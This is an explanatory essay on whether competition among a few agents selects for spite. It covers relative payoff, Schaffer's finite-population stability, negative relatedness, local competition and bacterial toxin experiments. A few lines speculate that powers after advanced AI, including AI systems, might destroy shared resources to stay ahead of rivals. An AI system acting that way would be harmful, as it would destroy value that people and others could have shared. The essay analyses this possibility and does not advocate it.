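# Does competition among a few powerful agents select for spite?

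## What does it mean to maximize relative payoff, and when is that spite?

In biology and game theory, spite is behaviour that harms another at a cost to the one doing the harm. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) describes it as an evolutionary puzzle, because it is hard to see how behaviour that leaves both sides worse off could emerge. Much of the puzzle depends on how one measures success.

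Suppose two agents hold 10 units each, and one of them can pay 1 unit to destroy 3 of the other's. If it pays, it ends with 9 and its rival with 7. An agent's absolute payoff is what it gets itself, whatever others get. Its relative payoff is its own payoff minus the average payoff of its rivals, which with a single rival is just the gap between the two. An agent that maximizes absolute payoff declines the offer, since 9 is less than 10. An agent that maximizes relative payoff accepts, since it moves from level to 2 ahead. (With more rivals, one victim's loss moves the average less.)

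An agent's attitude can also fall between these two. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz that covers this range by subtracting a fraction of the rival's payoff from the agent's own. A fraction of 0 gives the absolute maximizer and a fraction of 1 the relative one. In the example, giving up 1 unit to destroy 3 of the rival's becomes attractive once the fraction exceeds one third. The more harm an agent can do for each unit it gives up, the less ill will it needs to find the trade attractive.

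### Equilibrium

Game theorists give each agent a payoff for every combination of choices, a number that may stand for money, territory or offspring. They usually predict a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no agent can raise its absolute payoff by changing only its own choice. Suppose two agents can each give up 1 unit of their own payoff to destroy 3 units of the other's. The table shows the results, with the agent's own payoff before its rival's.

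| | Rival holds back | Rival harms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent holds back | 10, 10 | 7, 9 |
| Agent harms | 9, 7 | 6, 6 |

An agent that maximizes absolute payoff holds back whatever its rival does, because it gets 10 rather than 9 if the rival holds back and 7 rather than 6 if the rival harms it. Mutual restraint is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and both agents keep their 10. An agent that maximizes relative payoff harms its rival, because doing so improves the difference between their payoffs by 2 whatever the rival does. Two such agents harm each other and end with 6 each, neither ahead of the other.

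*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) formalizes relative payoff maximization as a "relative payoff game". If π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, a player's score is π(x, y) − π(y, x), its own payoff minus its opponent's. The two players' scores always add up to zero. Equal gains or losses cancel out, so an outcome of 10 each scores the same as an outcome of 6 each.

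### Selection and stability

Nothing so far requires evolution, which becomes relevant when payoffs determine which kinds of agent become common. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary proposals about those conditions, defines natural selection as differences in reproductive success that stem from heritable traits. In a broader sense, selection occurs when some traits become more common because the agents that have them survive longer, multiply faster or attract more imitators. Those agents can also be firms, states or computer programs.

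Fitness is the payoff that selection acts on, and biologists measure it in more than one way. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, count an individual's offspring that survive to adulthood. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* distinguishes absolute fitness, which predicts how the numbers of one genetic type will change, from relative fitness, which predicts how its share will change against another type. Suppose two strains of bacteria start with 100 cells each, and one grows to 200 while the other grows to 300. Both have grown in absolute terms, but the slower strain's share has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent, and if this continues, that strain will become rare even though its numbers never fall.

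Such a process can come to rest at an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) define as one that no mutant can beat once the whole population has adopted it. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the concept to finite populations, where a strategy is an ESS if a single deviator does no better than the others when they all use it.

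For the two agents in the table, restraint fails that test, although it is the Nash equilibrium. If both hold back and one starts to harm, the deviator has 9 and the other 7. Harming passes, because if both harm and one stops, the deviator has 7 and the other 9. Duersch and colleagues credit Schaffer with the observation that a game's finite-population ESS coincide with the symmetric Nash equilibria of its relative payoff game when choices are not randomized. Selection between two agents can therefore make them behave as if they were maximizing relative payoff, whatever they are trying to do. Schaffer called such behaviour "spiteful" and found more of it in smaller populations.

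Behavior that earns more than its rivals can spread by copying as well as by reproduction. Duersch and colleagues illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other. Both get 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose one driver is an imitator, who copies the opponent's last move whenever the opponent earned more, and begins by swerving. A patient maximizer of absolute payoff swerves every round and earns 3 each time. A maximizer of relative payoff goes straight and leads by 3 after one round, but must then keep going straight to protect that lead, because the imitator now goes straight too. Both earn 0 from then on, so the relative maximizer's lead stays at 3 while it gives up the 3 it could have earned in each later round by always swerving.

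### Harm with and without malice

Discussions of spite tend to conflate four things: selection on relative success, behaviour that sacrifices payoff to hurt a rival, a preference for the rival's loss, and harm done to gain security or profit. Selection on relative success can occur without any of the others. A strain of bacteria can increase its share of a population just by growing faster than another strain, without giving anything up or taking anything from the slower one, and it has no preferences or plans.

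Players can also sacrifice payoff without wishing anyone harm. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (Chalub and Souza, 2025) discusses a public-goods game in which each of N players may put one unit into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor r and is then split equally among all players, including those who put nothing in. When r is larger than N, each unit returns more than one unit to the player who contributed it, so a player maximizing absolute payoff contributes. A player who keeps the unit gives up that gain but still finishes exactly one unit ahead of every contributor.

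With four players and a factor of 6, each player nets 5 if all contribute. If one holds out, the holdout gets 4.5 and the other three get 3.5. The holdout has given up 0.5 to reduce each rival's payoff by 1.5, which is spiteful behaviour in the sense that matters for most of game theory: giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce a rival's by more. If players with higher payoffs multiply faster, Chalub and Souza expect holdouts to take over. But the holdout may not intend any harm, and may hold out because of laziness or a miscalculation. With a factor of 2, holding out would also raise the holdout's absolute payoff, from 1 to 1.5, so the same selection would favour holdouts without any sacrifice on their part.

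In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) urge biologists to distinguish explanations by survival value from explanations by mechanism. This distinction is useful in the public-goods game, where the fact that holdouts outcompete contributors explains why holding out is common but not what motivates any particular holdout.

An agent might be moved by a spiteful preference, a desire for others to do worse as an end in itself. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, distinguish spite by its motive from punishment, in which harm is a means of changing what the target does next. They cite two animal experiments in which subjects could remove a partner's access to food. Chimpanzees were most likely to do this after a theft, whereas capuchin monkeys were equally likely to do it to a better-off partner no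 matter how the partner had got the food. Watson and colleagues read the chimpanzees' behaviour as punishment and the capuchins' as spite. This reading is plausible but indirect, since the act is the same in both species and only the circumstances that trigger it differ.

In their own experiment, each of 346 online participants could spend up to 10 points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three points for every point spent, the same ratio as in the opening example. The partner could not respond. About 8 per cent lowered the score, 25 per cent left it alone and 66 per cent raised it. Most participants therefore did the opposite of what a maximizer of relative payoff would do. The setting may have encouraged kindness, because the instructions called the other player a "partner" throughout and the two were not competing for a prize.

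Harming others as a means to a later gain can look just like spite. A firm may sell below cost to drive out its competitors, a practice known as dumping, which Chalub and Souza relate to spite. The firm loses money at first, but if it expects to raise its prices once it is alone in the market, it is maximizing its own absolute profit over a longer period. Similarly, a state may pay to weaken a neighbour because it fears an attack.

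*Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* describes such relationships by the "stake" that one party perceives in another's fortunes. When the perceived stake is negative enough, actions that hurt both parties can emerge through evolution, calculation or learning. The motive for harm matters most when choosing a remedy. Better information can end the conflict if a state harms its neighbour because it overrates the threat, but it won't change an agent that values the neighbour's loss for its own sake.

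### Spite in biology and in economics

Biologists use the word "spite" more strictly than economists do. West and colleagues use a scheme from the biologist W. D. Hamilton that sorts social behaviour by its effects on the actor and the recipient.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Actor gains | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| Actor loses | Altruism | Spite |

Gains and losses in this scheme are lifetime effects on the absolute number of offspring that survive to adulthood. A bird that skips a meal to drive off a rival, and raises more young as a result, is selfish. An actor left with fewer surviving offspring has lost, even if it gets ahead of its neighbours. Evolutionary spite is behaviour that lowers the lifetime reproductive success of both actor and victim.

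Hamilton's rule shows how demanding this standard is. Selection favours a social trait when −C + RB > 0, where C is the cost to the actor, B the effect on the recipient, and R the genetic relatedness between them. For a spiteful trait, C is positive and B is negative, so the sum can exceed zero only if R is also negative. Patel and colleagues take negative R to mean that the victim is genetically less similar to the actor than are the bystanders who benefit when the victim stops competing with them. If an actor harms others at random, its victims are, on average, as similar to it as the bystanders are. R is then zero, and the trait can spread only if the harm brings the actor more surviving offspring. Patel and colleagues conclude that indiscriminate harm is selfish, however extreme.

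Their main example is the "super-territory", a territory larger than its holder needs. Some biologists have read this as spite because the holder produces fewer young as a result of the effort, while its neighbours lose resources and produce fewer still. Patel and colleagues reanalysed the model behind that reading and found that the holder's young face less competition for space when the neighbours produce fewer young, a benefit the earlier analysis had not attributed to the holder. When payoff is measured in surviving young, selection enlarges territories only as long as the holder gains. A super-territory is therefore selfish in the biologist's sense, but it is spiteful in the economist's sense if payoff is the number of young produced, since the holder gives up some of its own payoff to reduce its neighbours' by more.

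Krupp (*How to distinguish altruism from spite*, 2013) would instead classify harmful traits by their primary effects alone, according to Patel and colleagues, so super-territories would still count as spiteful. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* challenges the claim that strict spite requires an actor to pick its victims. In its model, individuals degrade the environment for those who come later, while also harming themselves and without regard to who the victims are. This behaviour can evolve even in local populations of 50. Distance in space and time may separate kin from non-kin here, as kin recognition does elsewhere. Firms and states have no kin in the genetic sense, so the economist's meaning of spite applies to them.

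### From two players to a few powers

*Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's concept to small sets of players, such as neighbouring countries. In its model, players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions of resources that they would accept in a Nash equilibrium, and fight instead. The stakes would be larger if advanced AI left most resources with a few powers (states, civilizations, organizations or AI systems that each control a large share of the total). Powers that cared about their lead over one another might destroy a good part of what they could have shared. But the two strains of bacteria were also selected on relative success, and neither harmed the other. Under which conditions does such selection lead players to harm others even when doing so leaves themselves worse off, and would a few powers after advanced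 AI meet those conditions?

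## Why does a small population reward harming others?

The simplest of these conditions is the number of competitors. Take a population of N agents that all have the same payoff, and let one of them give up c units to destroy b units of a rival's. The agent has N − 1 rivals, so when one of them loses b, their average falls by b/(N − 1). The agent's relative payoff changes by b/(N − 1) − c, and it gains ground when

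b > (N − 1)c.

The damage must therefore exceed the agent's own loss multiplied by the number of rivals. If each agent starts with 10 units and can give up 1 to destroy 3, as in the earlier examples, the result depends on N as follows.

| Agents (N) | Harming agent | Average of its rivals | Relative payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 7 | +2 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.5 | +0.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.25 | −0.25 |
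| 10 | 9 | 9.67 | −0.67 |

Suppose an agent can destroy three units of one rival's resources by giving up one unit of its own. Doing so improves its position relative to the average of its rivals if it has one or two of them, makes no difference if it has three, and worsens its position if it has four or more. An agent that could destroy 100 units for each unit it gave up would gain on that average in any population of up to 100, counting itself.

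The same threshold applies when an agent harms everyone it meets instead of picking one victim. *Signals and Spite in Fluctuating Populations* (Smead and Forber, 2019) analyses a game in which each individual's payoff is the average of its payoffs from interacting with all the others. In this game, spite earns more than restraint if and only if N < b/c + 1, which is the inequality above rearranged. With three agents and the payoffs of the running example, each agent earns the following.

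| Agents that harm | Each harming agent | Each restrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | – |

Harming agents earn 0.5 more than restrained ones in both mixed populations, so selection can lead all three agents to harm. Yet each agent that switches to harming lowers its own payoff by 1 (from 10 to 9, from 8.5 to 7.5, or from 7 to 6), and once all three have switched, each earns 6 instead of 10.

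The lead stays the same at each step because each act of harm reduces the harmer's payoff by one fixed amount and the victim's by another, whoever is involved. *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* (Heydon, 2023) relaxes this assumption in two models. In one, two spiteful individuals who meet each lose an extra amount, for example because they fight. This doesn't stop the first harmer, who has no other harmer to meet, but it slows the spread of harm. If the extra loss is 1 in the example, the first agent to harm still leads by 0.5, but two harming agents only draw level with the third. In the other model, two restrained individuals who meet each earn a bonus. A bonus of 1 cancels the first harmer's lead, so rewards from cooperation can keep harm out of a peaceful population.

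### From relative payoff to selection

Schaffer's 1988 condition for a finite-population ESS connects this arithmetic to selection. Suppose that every agent uses strategy x except one, which uses y. Let φ(y, x) be this deviator's payoff minus that of an agent using x. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) restates the condition: x is a finite-population ESS if and only if φ reaches its maximum at y = x, where it is zero.

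All the agents that use x earn the same, so the payoff of any one of them is also their average. φ is therefore the deviator's relative payoff, and under the condition no deviation can raise it above zero. Maximizing relative payoff against rivals that use x requires the same condition, so the link between the ESS and relative payoff maximization holds for any number of agents.

A Nash equilibrium requires only that the deviator's own payoff be highest at y = x, whatever happens to the others. In an infinite population the two tests usually agree, because one deviator cannot change the average payoff of the rest. In a finite population they can differ, because no agent meets itself. Neill (2004) notes in *Evolutionary stability for large populations* that a lone deviator meets N − 1 agents of the common type, while each of those meets the deviator and N − 2 of its own type. If the deviator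 harms everyone it meets, it never suffers the harm itself, but each of the others suffers it in one of N − 1 encounters, which gives the term b/(N − 1). This asymmetry is large among three agents and negligible among a thousand.

Even a large population rewards harming others when doing so doesn't lower an agent's own payoff, since with c = 0 the inequality holds for every N. In one of Neill's examples, agents of the common type earn 2 from each other. A mutant also earns 2 from them, but they earn 0 from the mutant, so a lone mutant does better than the others in a population of any finite size. Mutants earn −1 from each other, however, so their advantage disappears once there are three of them.

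Some games have no strategy that meets Schaffer's condition. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) shows that a game with two players and finitely many actions has a non-randomized strategy that meets it unless the relative payoff game resembles rock-paper-scissors, where every action loses to some other. Selection may then never settle on one strategy. The rock-paper-scissors pattern cannot arise with only two actions, so a choice between harm and restraint always has at least one stable outcome.

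### Who gains from the harm

In a population of fixed size, when one animal's young fail to fill a place, another's young fill it. Suppose three animals each produce 10 young, which compete on equal terms for three breeding places. Each parent can expect one surviving offspring. If one parent gives up 1 of its young to destroy 3 of another's, 26 young compete for the three places instead of 30.

| | Young | Expected survivors |
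|---|---|---|
| Harming parent | 9 | 1.04 |
| Victim | 7 | 0.81 |
| Bystander | 10 | 1.15 |

The harming parent's expected number of survivors rises slightly above 1, although it has fewer young than before. The bystander gains more and loses no young. With four parents and four places, the harming parent is back to exactly 1 expected survivor, and with five of each it drops to 0.98.

Patel and colleagues put the actor's share of the reduced competition at 1/N. The harmful act removes b + c young from the competition, or 4 in this example. The actor recovers a third of that among three parents, which is more than the 1 it gave up. Among four it just breaks even, and among five it recovers only 0.8. Following an argument by Tullock, Patel and colleagues liken indiscriminate harm to a public good for everyone except the victims. As with other public goods, each agent would do best if someone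 else paid for it, and the part that the provider keeps shrinks as the number of beneficiaries grows. (An agent with more than an equal share of the population would keep more than 1/N, and N can be a small neighbourhood if competition is mostly among neighbours.)

### Negative relatedness

Hamilton's rule, −C + RB > 0, leads to the same threshold through genetics, but only if one measures the relatedness R in a particular way. According to Frank (2013), Hamilton's first measure was only a rough description, and he refined it in 1970. Patel and colleagues recount that he also pointed out that year that if one measures genetic similarity against the whole population, including the actor, every other member has negative relatedness to the actor.

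Suppose that one animal in a population of four carries a new gene variant. The variant's frequency is 1/4 in the population as a whole but 0 among the other three. To get R, take the frequency among potential victims minus the frequency in the population, and divide by the actor's own frequency minus that of the population:

R = (0 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4) = −1/3.

For a population of N, the same calculation gives a relatedness of −1/(N − 1). For a harmful act, B = −b and C = c, so Hamilton's rule becomes −c + b/(N − 1) > 0, which is the inequality from the start of the section.

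Relatedness of this kind is negative when the victim is less likely to carry the actor's variant than a member drawn at random from the whole population, because a random draw sometimes picks the actor itself. The victim need not be a stranger or have unusual genes. R is −1 in a population of two but only −0.01 in a population of 101, where selection favors harm only if the victim loses more than 100 times as much as the actor does.

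### Spite or extreme selfishness?

Hamilton concluded that spite could evolve in a small enough population even if actors did not choose their victims. In 1979 Knowlton and Parker applied the idea to super-territories, which they described as "indiscriminate spite". Smead and Forber also use the word "spite" when an actor accepts an absolute loss for a relative advantage. Patel and colleagues reject the label, and their reanalysis of the territory model shows where they disagree.

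In the model, N animals live in several local groups, and each tries to hold a territory of a certain size. Each extra unit of territory reduces the number of young the holder produces by an amount a, but it also reduces the number its neighbours produce, so there is less competition for space. Selection stops enlarging territories when they reach a size of 1/(aN). If a is 0.05, this size is 2 units in a population of 10, 1 unit in a population of 20 and 0.1 units in a population of 200.

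In this model, how far the young disperse does not affect this size, because two effects cancel exactly. If the young settle close to home, an animal's neighbours tend to be its relatives, which favours smaller territories. But its young also compete more closely with the neighbours' young, which favours larger ones.

Patel and colleagues arrive at the same 1/(aN) as Parker and Knowlton, so the two sides agree on what selection produces. They disagree about how to count the benefit that the actor gets back when competition falls. Hamilton's approach includes the actor among the many members of the population who benefit. The cost term then contains only the young that the actor gives up, and the returning benefit goes into the relatedness term, as if the actor had gained through others' genes. Patel and colleagues keep the actor separate from both victims and bystanders, so the returning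 benefit counts as the actor's own gain.

In the example of the three parents, the actor loses under Hamilton's accounting because its young drop from 10 to 9, but gains under the alternative because its expected survivors rise from 1 to 1.04. Patel and colleagues have the better case under the biologist's definition of spite, which counts survivors.

The label matters to biologists looking for evolutionary spite, which Patel and colleagues expect only where actors can single out less related victims. But it doesn't affect whether selection favours the harm, or at what population sizes. The mechanism is more useful for understanding competitors without genes. Harming a rival can leave the actor better off in the end only if the rival's loss frees something the actor can take.

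### Extinction and chance

Hamilton doubted that spite in small populations mattered much in nature, because he expected such populations to die out. He compared the process to "a final infection that kills failing twigs of the evolutionary tree". Smead and Forber tested this argument with simulated populations whose size could change. In each generation, an individual's chance of reproducing was 10 per cent plus its payoff from the game. Its risk of dying was the population size divided by a "carrying capacity", a measure of how much life the environment can support. Runs began with one to ten individuals of each type and lasted 10,000 generations. Harming another individual reduced the victim's payoff by 0.7 units and the harmer's own by between 0.01 and 0.05.

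At a carrying capacity of 100, spiteful populations tended to go extinct. At 200, spite regularly evolved and persisted if the loss to the spiteful individual's own fitness was small enough. At 400, restraint prevailed.

The model's equations suggest why. At a cost of 0.01, harming others is advantageous in populations of up to 70. With a carrying capacity of 200, births and deaths balance at about 162 individuals if all show restraint, but at 20 if all are spiteful. A new population is small enough for harm to be advantageous, and if spite takes over early, it keeps the population that way. If restraint spreads first, the population grows too large for harm to be advantageous. With a carrying capacity of 100, a spiteful population balances at only 10 individuals, and a short run of bad luck can wipe it out. Hamilton was therefore right about very small populations, but spite can last in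 somewhat larger ones.

Spite that spares its own kind largely avoids this danger. Smead and Forber added a strategy that harms only individuals using a different strategy. Once everyone has adopted it, nobody harms anyone, and the population can grow as large as a peaceful one. This conditional spite came to predominate in at least 89 per cent of runs for every combination of cost and carrying capacity in that set.

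A single conditionally spiteful individual among restrained ones faces the usual threshold, b > (N − 1)c, but its advantage grows as others adopt the strategy. Once conditionally spiteful individuals make up more than a fraction c/(b + c) of the population, they earn more than restrained ones, however large the population is. If spending 1 unit destroys 3, that fraction is a quarter. The simulations favoured the strategy by starting with similar numbers of each type. When only mutation could introduce it, with a cost of 0.1 and a carrying capacity of 200, conditional spite predominated in 2.4 per cent of populations after 10,000 generations and in 61.7 per cent after a million. The strategy also depends on individuals being able to tell who shares it.

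Chance affects small populations even when they are in no danger of extinction. A trait can become more or less common because some of its bearers happen to have more offspring than others, which biologists call drift. Schaffer's condition leaves out drift, and Neill notes that in a very small population drift may allow an inferior strategy to take over.

Suppose the agents in the running example reproduce one at a time. At each step, one agent has an offspring, which replaces an agent picked at random. An agent's chance of being the one to reproduce is proportional to its payoff. The table compares a single harming agent's chance of taking over the population with 1/N, the chance for a mutant that has no effect on payoffs.

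| Agents (N) | Harming agent takes over | Neutral mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 19% | 20% |
| 10 | 7% | 10% |

Among three agents, selection raises the harming agent's chance by only about 2 percentage points, and among five, it lowers that chance by about 1. Selection would be stronger if each agent were not guaranteed at least 6 units, because the same differences would then be larger relative to their payoffs. But with so few agents, the direction of selection is a poor guide to what will happen in any one population, and it becomes visible only across many populations or repetitions.

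Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, show that selection on strategies can become stronger as a population shrinks. In the example, selection for harm also becomes stronger as N falls, because b/(N − 1) increases, and it is strongest between two agents.

Selection and drift can also combine against cooperation. Forber and Smead (2014), in *An Evolutionary Paradox for Prosocial Behavior*, found that larger benefits from cooperation can make it less likely to evolve, even when cooperating is an individual's best choice whatever others do. In their model, prosocial individuals confer a benefit on everyone they meet, and spiteful ones accept a small loss to withhold it. Heydon describes two effects behind this result. The "spite effect", derived above, is that withholding a larger benefit does more damage, so selection favours spite in larger populations than it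 would if the benefit were small. The "nearly neutral effect" is that, as payoffs rise, the loss from being spiteful shrinks relative to them, so drift decides more of the outcomes.

Suppose half of a population of 100 is prosocial, and spite lowers an individual's own payoff by 0.1. Leaving the spite effect aside, spiteful individuals earn 6.7 per cent less than prosocial ones if meeting a prosocial individual raises one's payoff from 1 to 2, but only 0.7 per cent less if it raises the payoff from 1 to 26.

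To isolate the nearly neutral effect, Forber and Smead changed the payoffs as if each individual could also meet itself, which removes the asymmetry behind the spite effect. Selection then never favours spite if it lowers the actor's own payoff. Spite still took over a growing proportion of the simulated populations as the benefit increased, approaching one half. Chance alone would produce a proportion of one half if both types started out equally common, so finding spite in many small populations is weak evidence that selection favoured it. Comparing these results with the original simulations is more informative, because for any given benefit, spite generally evolved more often when the asymmetry was present.

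## Can local competition have the same effect in a large population?

The N in the inequality b > (N − 1)c counts the agents that compete for survival, and it can be much smaller than the whole population. Seedlings under one tree compete for the light that reaches that spot, however large the forest is. In his thesis *Developments in the theory of social evolution*, which includes his work with West on spite, Gardner (2004) agrees with Hamilton that spite needs a tiny population, but argues that the relevant population is "that of the competitive arena".

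The scale of competition is how far an agent's rivals for survival are its immediate neighbours rather than the whole population. Gardner measures it by a, the share of an agent's competitors that are local. An agent's fitness is its own success divided by that of its average competitor:

fitness = own success / [a × local average + (1 − a) × global average].

Suppose a very large population consists of groups of three unrelated agents with 10 units each, and one agent gives up 1 unit to destroy 3 of a neighbour's. The first agent now has 9 units, the three agents in its group average 8.67, and the population average stays at 10.

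| Share of competition that is local | Average competitor | Fitness of harming agent | Damage needed per unit given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.67 | 1.04 | more than 2 |
| 75% | 9.00 | 1.00 | more than 3 |
| 50% | 9.33 | 0.96 | more than 5 |
| 0% | 10.00 | 0.90 | no amount is enough |

In groups of n, the harm lowers the average competitor's success by a(b + c)/n, so selection favors it when b > (n/a − 1)c. This is the earlier inequality with n/a in place of N. A group of three in which half the competition is local therefore has the same threshold as a population of six.

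The value of a depends on what happens to a group that weakens itself by infighting. If every group fills the same number of places in the next generation, competition is local and the group loses nothing. If groups fill places in proportion to their output, the group loses places to other groups. The scale of competition can differ between the sexes of one species. In some fig wasps, wingless males hatch, mate and die inside a single fig, so they compete only with the other males there, while females fly off and compete for figs with females from across the population. Gardner notes that males of some of these species have jaws that can cut off a rival's head.

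### Telling relatives from strangers

In the previous section's territory model, the effects of living among relatives and of competing with them cancelled out, so the size of the whole population still set the limit on harm. An agent can avoid this cancellation by harming only non-relatives, because its relatives then get part of what the victims lose.

Suppose ten bacteria share a patch, each would leave 10 descendants, and five of them carry a gene for a toxin. One carrier bursts, leaving no descendants, and its toxin kills three other cells.

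| Victims | Carriers' descendants | Others' descendants | Carriers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Three non-carriers | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Three cells at random (on average) | 26.7 | 33.3 | 44% |

If the descendants compete only for places in this patch, a toxin that spares carriers raises the carriers' share from a half to two thirds, while one that kills at random lowers it. If they compete with a large outside population in which the gene is rare, the gene becomes rarer with either toxin, because its carriers have fewer descendants than before and outsiders take most of the places that the victims would have filled.

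For such toxins, Gardner gives the relatedness between a producer and its victims as R = −ak/(1 − ak), where a is how local competition is (1 if purely local) and k is the producer's clone's share of the group. If competition is purely local and the clone makes up half the group, R is −1, the same as in a population of two. The group may hold millions of cells, but each clone counts as one competitor in calculating relatedness. Many copies of one AI system might count as one competitor in the same way.

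Bacteria don't need senses to recognize their relatives. The gene for the toxin sits next to a gene for immunity to it, so cells that inherit one usually inherit the other, and the toxin doesn't harm them. Biologists call a gene that both marks its carriers and makes them treat other carriers differently a "greenbeard". Gardner also cites the red fire ant, in which workers that carry a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it. Like the conditional spite described in the previous section, a harmful greenbeard gains little while it is rare, but in a small group of competitors it can become common by chance, even if it remains rare elsewhere.

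When Gardner wrote, it was not yet known whether male fig wasps could recognize their brothers. Recognition would make a large difference. If a male has nine rivals and three of them are brothers with a relatedness of one half, his relatedness to the other six is −1/3 on Gardner's formula, compared with −1/9 if he had no brothers there. Selection would then favor fighting a stranger if it reduced the stranger's fitness by more than three times as much as it reduced his own, rather than nine times.

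*The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite*, whose model was described earlier, finds that selection favours either altruism or spite depending on whether an individual's descendants tend to be where its effects on the environment end up. A pollutant that drifts away from the polluter's offspring harms mostly strangers, so the polluter can spare its kin without recognising them.

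### Experiments with bacterial toxins

*Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that causes opportunistic infections, makes toxins called pyocins that kill other strains of its own species. In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) used a strain that makes one pyocin and a strain that is sensitive to it. Making the toxin slows the producers' growth, and some producer cells may have to burst to release it, although this is uncertain for the pyocin they used.

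The experimenters first modelled an infinite population in which two cells start each patch. The toxin reduces a producer's growth by c and a sensitive neighbour's by b. If all competition is local, producers gain whenever b exceeds c, the same threshold as for two agents. If all competition is global, they gain only once they make up more than c/b of the whole population. When c is 1 per cent and b is 10 per cent, the model's approximate formula gives producers the following advantage over their average competitor.

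| Producers' share of the population | Local competition | Global competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.46% | −0.89% |
| 10% | +4.05% | 0 |
| 50% | +2.25% | +2.00% |
| 90% | +0.45% | +0.80% |

The scale of competition therefore matters most while producers are rare. Once they are common, their toxin also inhibits much of the wider population.

In the main experiment, half of the bacteria were producers at the start, and each population occupied six tubes of broth. Some populations had both strains in every tube, while others had one strain per tube. To make competition global, the experimenters pooled all the tubes after ten hours of growth and drew the founders of the next round from the mixture, so a tube with more growth contributed more founders. To make it local, they grew colonies from each tube on a separate plate and picked the plates at random, which removed the advantage of growing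 more. The experiment ran for five rounds, with six replicates.

| | Local competition | Global competition |
|---|---|---|
| Both strains in each tube | Producers gained | Producers gained |
| One strain in each tube | No significant change | Sensitive strain took over completely |

Producers did better under local competition (P < 0.015) and much better when the strains shared tubes (P < 0.0001). Inglis and colleagues call this the first empirical support for the idea that local competition favours spite. But the effect of local competition tended to be larger with one strain per tube, where the toxin never reached a victim and local competition only protected the producers from the consequences of growing more slowly. This protection may account for much of the measured effect. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that producers need to be near their victims than that local competition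 favours harming them. Starting with 1 per cent producers would have been a better test, since the model predicts that local competition has a much larger effect there than at 50 per cent.

In separate four-day contests within single tubes, the same researchers varied the producers' starting frequency. Producers could increase from a starting share of 1 per cent and had their greatest advantage at 50 per cent, but at the lowest frequency the toxin did them more harm than good. A control mutant without the toxin gene had no comparable advantage over the sensitive strain in a shared tube, so the toxin explains most of the producers' success.

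Inglis, Brown and Buckling (2012), in *Spite versus cheats*, repeated these contests in low-iron broth, with producers starting at seven frequencies from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent. Producers again did best at intermediate frequencies. When producers are rare, sensitive cells take most of the resources that the toxin frees, and when producers are very common, there are few sensitive cells left to kill.

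The pattern changed when the sensitive bacteria were "cheats", which released few of the molecules these bacteria use to gather iron but used those released by the producers. Producers then did well at high frequencies too. When they are common, the iron they gather makes them grow faster, so the fixed burden of the toxin matters less. As the cheats spread, they can also bring the producers' share down from very high levels towards intermediate ones, where the toxin helps producers most. Cooperation among relatives can thus make harming outsiders more beneficial. The conflict still harmed the bacteria as a whole, as infections of caterpillars reached lower densities with the toxin producer than with the mutant that lacked the toxin.

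Local competition favours harm but isolation does not, and in nature, movement between groups reduces both. It makes competition more global, which works against harm, but it also brings strains into contact, which gives toxin producers victims. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment on bacteria that live in nematode worms, in which more dispersal led to more toxin production.

### Success against the last opponent

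Competition is most local when an agent's success depends on a single opponent. Evolutionary game theorists usually describe selection with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to its average payoff minus the population's average. Under this equation, an agent gains nothing by harming another, because the harm cannot change the average payoff of an infinite population.

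Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, compare each agent with the opponent it has just met instead. If a(i, j) is the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, and xᵢ is the share of agents using i, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ [a(i, j) − a(j, i)].

The term in square brackets is the agent's relative payoff in one encounter, and the sum weights it by how often each kind of encounter occurs. To cover intermediate cases, Morgan and Steiglitz replace the payoff in the standard equation with a(i, j) − α·a(j, i). As in the first section, α is the fraction of the rival's payoff that is subtracted, but here it describes how selection works, not what any agent wants. Only the comparison with the whole population counts when α is 0, and only the comparison with the opponent counts when α is 1.

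*How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* restates a result by Hilbe that helps to interpret α. When an infinite population interacts and reproduces in random groups of N, selection follows the standard equation with each payoff a(i, j) reduced by [a(i, j) + a(j, i)]/N. Apart from a constant that affects only the speed of change, this is Morgan and Steiglitz's equation with α = 1/(N − 1), where N − 1 is the number of rivals each individual has in its group. The threshold of one third in the running example therefore corresponds to the break-even group size of four.

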